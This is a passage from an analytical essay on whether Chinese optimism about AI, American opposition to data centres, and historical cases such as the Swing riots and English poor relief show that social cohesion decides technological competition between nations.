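Wang, citing Stanford University, writes that 84 percent of Chinese people are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, but does not give the survey question or the sample. Stanford's 2025 AI Index has very similar figures, 83 percent for China and 39 percent for the United States, from an online survey by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and a person could answer yes and still be afraid of losing a job to AI.

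Online surveys also miss part of the population. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the country as a whole. Such people are more likely than farmers or migrant workers to have gained from new technology.

Censorship makes survey answers from China harder to interpret. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes strict controls on the media, universities and online content. People who suspect that officials might see their answers have a reason to praise a technology that the government promotes. Censorship can also change what people sincerely believe if they seldom read about AI going wrong.

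But Bequelin also gives good reasons for Chinese people to be optimistic. Output per person has grown nearly fiftyfold since the late 1970s, and most people have seen their housing, transport and health care improve. The gap with the United States is also too large to dismiss easily. If the American share is less than half of China's 84 percent, the two publics would be equally hopeful only if at least half of the optimistic Chinese answers were due to sampling or insincerity. Chinese people are therefore probably more optimistic about AI, though nobody can say by how much.

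People who welcome AI may still not accept its drawbacks. In the Annenberg survey, Americans who used AI often were more hopeful about it but opposed data centres almost as much as everyone else. A Chinese office worker could likewise welcome AI in general but resist being replaced by it.

### Jobs and driverless taxis in China

Losing a job is especially risky in China, as the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey explains in The Korea Times. Public social spending is about 10 percent of economic output, less than half the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only a small share of the unemployed receive unemployment benefits. The system is meant to help workers through a temporary downturn, but someone whose occupation has disappeared needs help for longer. The household registration system also still puts hundreds of millions of rural migrants at a disadvantage.

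Young people in China were struggling to find work before AI could do much office work. The official urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months and resumed with a new measure that excluded students. Shapiro, in The Ideas Letter, sees rising youth unemployment and weak consumption as signs that Chinese officials do not have the problem fully under control.

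The Chinese state has pressed employers to keep their staff. Frey writes that in late April 2026 a Chinese court ruled that an AI company could not dismiss an employee simply because it had automated his job. State media have criticised companies for considering layoffs because of AI and argued that companies have a duty to protect their workers.

The ruling doesn't stop a company from using AI, but a rule like it could delay the savings. Suppose AI lets a company with 100 employees do the same work with 60. If it cannot dismiss anyone and 5 percent of its staff leave each year, it will take about ten years to get down to 60. The company could gain sooner by giving the other 40 useful work, which is easier when the economy is growing quickly. A real company's losses would also depend on how strictly other courts apply the principle.

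Driverless taxis are the best-known case of China holding back a technology, but the reason is disputed. Shapiro attributes the delay partly to concern for drivers' jobs. Frey writes that regulators reportedly suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide after many robotaxis failed at once in Wuhan, where drivers had long petitioned the authorities to slow the rollout. So the immediate reason was safety, though the suspension also gave the drivers what they wanted. If regulators keep refusing licences long after companies have fixed the fault, Shapiro's explanation will look much stronger.

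### Trading speed for stability

Frey argues that China slows AI down because it cannot offer displaced workers much security. If losing a job did not mean losing an income, workers would have less reason to resist AI and officials would have less reason to worry. Frey's historical examples include Chinese craft guilds and English poor relief. Among current systems, Frey prefers Denmark's, where companies can dismiss workers fairly easily but the state pays those workers generous benefits and helps them retrain. Such a system costs money, but it maintains stability with little effect on the speed of AI adoption.

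China seems to be giving up some speed for stability, but only in certain industries. Its government is promoting AI across most of the economy, and a pause on robotaxis would do little harm to that effort. A broad rule against dismissing people whose jobs AI can do would matter far more, because it would apply to the offices where AI is currently most useful.

The US federal government has mostly favoured rapid AI development, supporting data centres and trying to limit state regulation. Meanwhile, Frey says unemployment insurance is reaching a shrinking share of people out of work. Towns and states are now slowing data centre construction, which may protect their water supplies and keep electricity bills down but doesn't help lawyers or programmers who lose their jobs. Slower construction could therefore delay AI development without making the country much more stable.

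American opposition to data centres could harm the AI industry more than Chinese caution about robotaxis, because companies need data centres both to develop models and to run them. However, the United States starts with a large advantage in compute.

### Whether opposition has cost the United States capacity

Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much computing capacity the United States has lost to local opposition. The American share of the world's new AI compute, which was still rising in the first half of 2026, is a poor test of that loss because a data centre that opened in 2026 probably got its permits well before then. Most of the projects that opponents stopped this year would have opened later.

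The hardware for the Colossus supercomputer cost about $23 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $260 billion of projects that Heatmap counted would have provided about 11 gigawatts. This estimate is rough because newer chips cost more, which would lower it, and some of the announced sums may leave out chips, which would raise it.

Dagens PS reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that American data centres of all kinds will need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. If all 11 gigawatts had been due by then and no company replaced them elsewhere, the loss would be about a sixth of that. The real loss by 2027 is probably much smaller, because companies will replace some of the projects and others would have opened later.

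The next table shows estimates of how much such losses would reduce the American lead in models. The estimates use the relationship between compute and capability from the IFP analysis described earlier. They assume that training compute falls in proportion to these losses, that China's compute stays the same, and that distillation still recovers half of the lead.

| American compute lost | Remaining advantage over China | Reduction in the lead |
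|---|---|---|
| None | 7 times | None |
| One-sixth | 5.8 times | About 2 weeks |
| One-quarter | 5.3 times | About 3 weeks |
| One-half | 3.5 times | About 7 weeks |

On these assumptions, the United States would stay ahead of China even if it lost half of its compute. The effect on the use of AI could be larger, because a company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers, however good its model is. The losses would also matter more if AI-accelerated research made each chip more valuable, or if they continued for years while China's chip production grew.

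Goldman expects only about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about half of the capacity planned for 2028. Local opposition causes some of these delays, while equipment shortages and slow grid connections cause others. To separate these causes, researchers would need to record why each project was late and how many gigawatts it involved. They could also track whether projects that local governments reject are built elsewhere, since a data centre that opens six months late in the next county is a much smaller loss to the country than one that is never built.

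If Hinojosa imposes a moratorium, Texas should provide an early test of whether opposition can limit data-centre construction nationally. If construction falls there and rises by as much in other states, opposition will mainly have changed where companies build. If the national total falls behind plans even where grid connections and chips are available, opposition will be limiting how much they build. Companies might also build more abroad, although Trump has threatened to penalise those that do. A falling American share of new AI chips, or finished chips kept in storage because there is no site for them, would be a clearer sign that opposition is holding the United States back than another quarter of cancelled projects.

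For China, the equivalent evidence would be whether regulators resume robotaxi licences and whether companies that automate work can reduce their staff. Pollsters could also test how many people hide their views by using a list experiment, in which each person gets a list of statements and says only how many they agree with. Half the people, chosen at random, get one extra statement, such as "AI will make my life worse". The difference between the two groups' average answers shows what share of people agree with the extra statement, without anyone having to admit it.

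## What earlier technological contests show about social cohesion

The view that social cohesion matters more relies heavily on history, because polls and elections can show whether people accept AI today but not whether a united country ends up stronger than a divided one decades later. The most useful historical cases are those where a social strength clearly came before the technological success.

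### Why Britain industrialised before France

Mazarr told RAND that French scientists did as much as British ones to advance the technology of the industrial era. He said Britain pulled ahead because its society was friendlier to entrepreneurs, it had more private capital to invest, and its networks of engineers adopted and experimented with new machines. Mazarr and colleagues cite an index of industrialisation, set at 100 for Britain in 1900, on which Britain scored 87 in 1880 and France scored 28.

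None of these strengths is social cohesion in the usual sense, because a country can have bold investors and skilled engineers while its social classes hate each other.

Mazarr also credits 50 to 75 years of reform, which improved working conditions, restricted child labour and changed the political system. But he dates the reform movements from the 1830s, when Britain was already the leading industrial country, so they cannot explain how it became the leader. They also did not keep it in the lead. The 2024 paper counts mid- to late-Victorian Britain among the societies with an effective social contract, yet Britain began to fall behind in mass production in that period.

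Economic historians disagree about why Britain industrialised first. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were worth inventing there. Suppose a machine costs 30 a year to own and run and does the work of two people. It saves money if each worker earns 20 a year, but loses money if each earns 12. French engineers could have understood such a machine but had no reason to build it, because wages there were lower. Other historians emphasise secure property rights, which let investors expect to keep their profits. Britain differed from France in several of these ways at once, so comparing the two countries cannot show which difference mattered most.

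Poor relief is the best evidence in this comparison that social cohesion mattered. England spent 7.5 times as much per head on it as France in the 1780s, according to *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013). By the end of that decade, France was in revolution. The English system dated from 1601, so in this case the social strength came before the technological lead.

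### Threshing machines and riots

In Britain, the Luddites, mostly textile workers, began smashing machines. The government sent in the army in 1812 and made machine-breaking punishable by death, as Frey recalls in The Korea Times.

Economists have studied the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832 more closely. Farm workers and village craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents, in which they burned property, attacked officials and broke threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Each worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as by hand.

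*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32. It used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate the machines across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

That comparison could be misleading, because farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils rather than heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more riots in the 1830s, but noticeably more unrest had not occurred there before. This is strong evidence that the machines themselves caused riots.

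By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, which is implausibly high because most machines never appeared in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertised machine. If the records include about one machine in nine, each actual machine led to roughly 0.7 extra riots.

The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes nearer to industrial towns, where people could more easily find other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth regard both results as tentative because they could not use the soil method for them.

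The army eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Britain was the world's leading industrial country during the largest wave of unrest in English history, which seriously weakens any simple claim that a divided society loses its technological lead. Caprettini and Voth also cite research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed, so some of the reforms Mazarr admires may have resulted from conflict.

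Opposition did hold technology back locally. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that areas hit by the riots adopted new technology and produced patents more slowly for decades. This finding deserves less weight than the others because it does not appear in the published article.

Voters can also stop a technology nationwide. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because a narrow majority rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Austria could get its electricity in other ways and remained rich. A country that refused a technology with as many uses as AI would probably lose much more.

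### Poor relief as a cushion

Under the Old Poor Law, each English parish had to tax local property to support its poor. Frey calls this system a "shock absorber" that helped keep factories running. He relies on Greif and Iyigun's study of 39 English counties, which measured relief at six dates between 1685 and 1815 and counted food riots in the years after each date. Counties where relief per head was one standard deviation higher, a large but not unusual difference, had about half as many food riots.

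Other results in the study give Frey less support. The effect faded in the early 19th century, and after 1815 counties with more relief had more food riots. Farmers had begun buying threshing machines much faster after 1810, so relief seems to have stopped working just as farm labourers needed it. Food riots are also a poor measure of resistance to machines. Of 101 major riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, 21 were about food and 13 about new technology. Counties with more relief also had more protests over land and enclosure.

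Greif and Iyigun think poor relief stopped working because it encouraged population growth, so more people competed for work and food. But the counties in the worst distress after 1815 may simply have needed more relief. Block and Somers's *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* draws on four decades of research to argue that the best-known relief policy of the period, which topped up low wages, could not have had the effects people attributed to it.

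Relief may also have encouraged invention. Greif and Iyigun (2012), in *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*, found more patents in counties with more relief and fewer in counties with more food riots. With more relief, an inventor had less to fear from angry workers and less to lose if a project failed. But they add that the benefit depended critically on other conditions, including good political institutions, large markets and mechanical skill. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *Social Organizations, Violence, and Modern Growth*, went further and claimed that differences between English and Chinese social institutions explain why England modernised first, but comparisons among English counties cannot establish that.

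Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. This is sensible, but his study of the Swing riots with Caprettini did not test it. They lacked the data to account for discontent with the Poor Law, and the riots happened in a country with some of the most generous poor relief in Europe.

### Guilds and China's late start

Frey also writes that craft guilds, which regulated a trade and protected its members, resisted machines for centuries and delayed China's industrialisation by two hundred years. But Moll-Murata (2008), in *Chinese Guilds from the Seventeenth to the Twentieth Centuries*, writes that the associations most like European guilds began to multiply in China only from the mid-18th century, and that their numbers soared from the mid-19th. Guilds may have slowed mechanisation after that, but they probably do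 not explain why China had not industrialised earlier.

Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018) argue in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* that industrialisation depends on how strongly towns compete. A guild can keep a machine out of its own town, but its members lose sales if customers can easily buy from a nearby town that uses the machine. Their model correctly predicts when the Industrial Revolution began and when China fell behind, but with so few dates to match, a different model might do equally well.

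Desmet and Parente similarly argue that Europe industrialised after guilds lost the power to resist new technology in the 18th century. If they are right, this complicates the cohesion view, because guilds were cohesive groups that looked after their members, and their unity allowed them to keep machines out.

### Rival explanations of the Cold War

Shapiro and Mazarr agree that the West won the Cold War because of the kind of societies it had, but they credit different features. In The Ideas Letter, Shapiro describes full employment policies, strong unions, public housing and social insurance as "vital instruments of geopolitical power". The Soviet Union could mobilise resources quickly, but it relied on coercion, and its lack of legitimacy eventually led to its collapse. Mazarr says that the United States and its allies won because they were more open, inventive and adaptable. An essay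 in Mint emphasises economics, arguing that the Soviet bloc's failure to keep up with the industrial revolution of the late 20th century helped to bring down its governments.

Shapiro's explanation fits Western Europe better than the United States, which led the alliance with a smaller welfare state. Soviet citizens also had guaranteed jobs and cheap housing, so social protection alone cannot explain the outcome of the Cold War. Shapiro could reply that protection works only if people consent to the system that provides it. That would bring him closer to Mazarr, who puts more weight on political openness.

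But openness is different from unity. In 1968 Americans were bitterly divided over race and the Vietnam War, and the following year American astronauts landed on the Moon. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 under a repressive government. These cases show that a country can lead in an advanced technology without being united or free, at least when the state spends heavily on a single goal. They offer less evidence about whether such a country can spread new technology through its whole economy.

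### Free institutions and willing customers

The Mint essay builds a rival theory on this distinction. It argues that an industrial revolution takes a long series of inventions that build on each other. A one-party state can produce an isolated success such as Sputnik or DeepSeek, but sustained invention requires secure property rights, enforceable contracts, independent courts and investors who take risks. It also requires customers, and high American wages give companies a reason to buy labour-saving machines, while China has weak demand, falling prices and high unemployment.

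The essay overstates its case when it claims that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism. Only a small minority of British men could vote in 1800. Mazarr and colleagues describe Germany and Japan as partly aristocratic or oligarchic when they industrialised, and Frey notes that South Korea and Taiwan industrialised partly by suppressing independent unions. The essay's defenders could reply that most of these countries were catching up with technology invented elsewhere. That would still mean a repressive state can catch up, which may be all China needs to do to keep an American advantage from lasting.

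Frey adds that South Korea and Taiwan could suppress unions because they were also giving people factory jobs and a better life. China would find this harder as its growth slows. Chinese households save heavily because they worry about their jobs. A stronger safety net might therefore reassure workers and encourage families to spend more, which would help China on either theory.

The theories' predictions differ most clearly for a country with independent courts, rich customers and angry politics. The institutional theory predicts that such a country will keep inventing, while the cohesion view predicts that its politics will weaken it. The United States now fits this description fairly well, so its next few decades will test the theories better than most of the older cases do.

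### Problems with the historical evidence

Mazarr reports that his team found no nation that rose to global predominance and stayed dynamic for long without national ambition. We can learn little from this without knowing how many unsuccessful nations were also ambitious. Suppose 100 nations compete, ten rise to the top, and all ten are ambitious. If 80 of the other 90 are ambitious too, only one ambitious nation in nine succeeds. If ambition made no difference, we would expect about one of the ten unambitious nations to succeed, so finding none is weak evidence that ambition matters.

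The team did study failures, including the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union, but it knew the outcome of each case. The 2024 paper credits the United States with an effective social contract from the early 20th century until at least the 1970s, although racial segregation was legal in the South for most of that time. It also says that a contract covering only the most important groups may be enough for stability. With criteria this loose, an analyst could find an effective social contract in almost any successful country.

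Assessments of Japan depend on the date chosen. Its economy grew by more than 7.5 percent a year from the 1950s to 1973, and by 1970 it seemed one of the great successes of the industrial age. Since 1990, growth has mostly been between 0 and 2 percent. Mazarr and colleagues say that Japan still has a strong national identity, so unity evidently was not enough to sustain its earlier growth.

They rightly call their account of what nations need "a hypothesis, not a definitive finding", and the 2022 study lists other influences such as geography, population and sound finances. The studies of English parishes and counties avoid some of these problems because they compare many places under one government. But they explain local riots and patents, and a country with many quiet parishes is not necessarily powerful.

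The historical record supports a narrower claim than Mazarr's or Shapiro's. Machines that suddenly remove people's income can cause violence, though violence is probably less likely when people can find other work nearby. Relief for the poor also sometimes reduced unrest. No one has yet proven that social cohesion decides which great power wins.

### If AI changes societies in years

Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and the Swing riots began 44 years later. The Poor Law was almost two centuries old when the first large factories opened. If AI transforms work within five or ten years, a country will mostly have to rely on the unemployment insurance, schools and courts it already has.

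Workers displaced by AI might also have fewer other jobs to turn to. A thresher near a growing town could look for work in a mill, but an accountant cannot switch occupations as easily if AI is replacing lawyers, programmers and clerks at the same time. The Swing riots suggest that having fewer alternatives would make unrest worse, though modern unemployment benefits might offset some of the effect.

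The Swing riots began in August 1830 and spread quickly, and rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. But the army soon restored order, and Britain remained the leading industrial power for decades. Opponents of data centres may have more power over AI than the rioters had over British industry.
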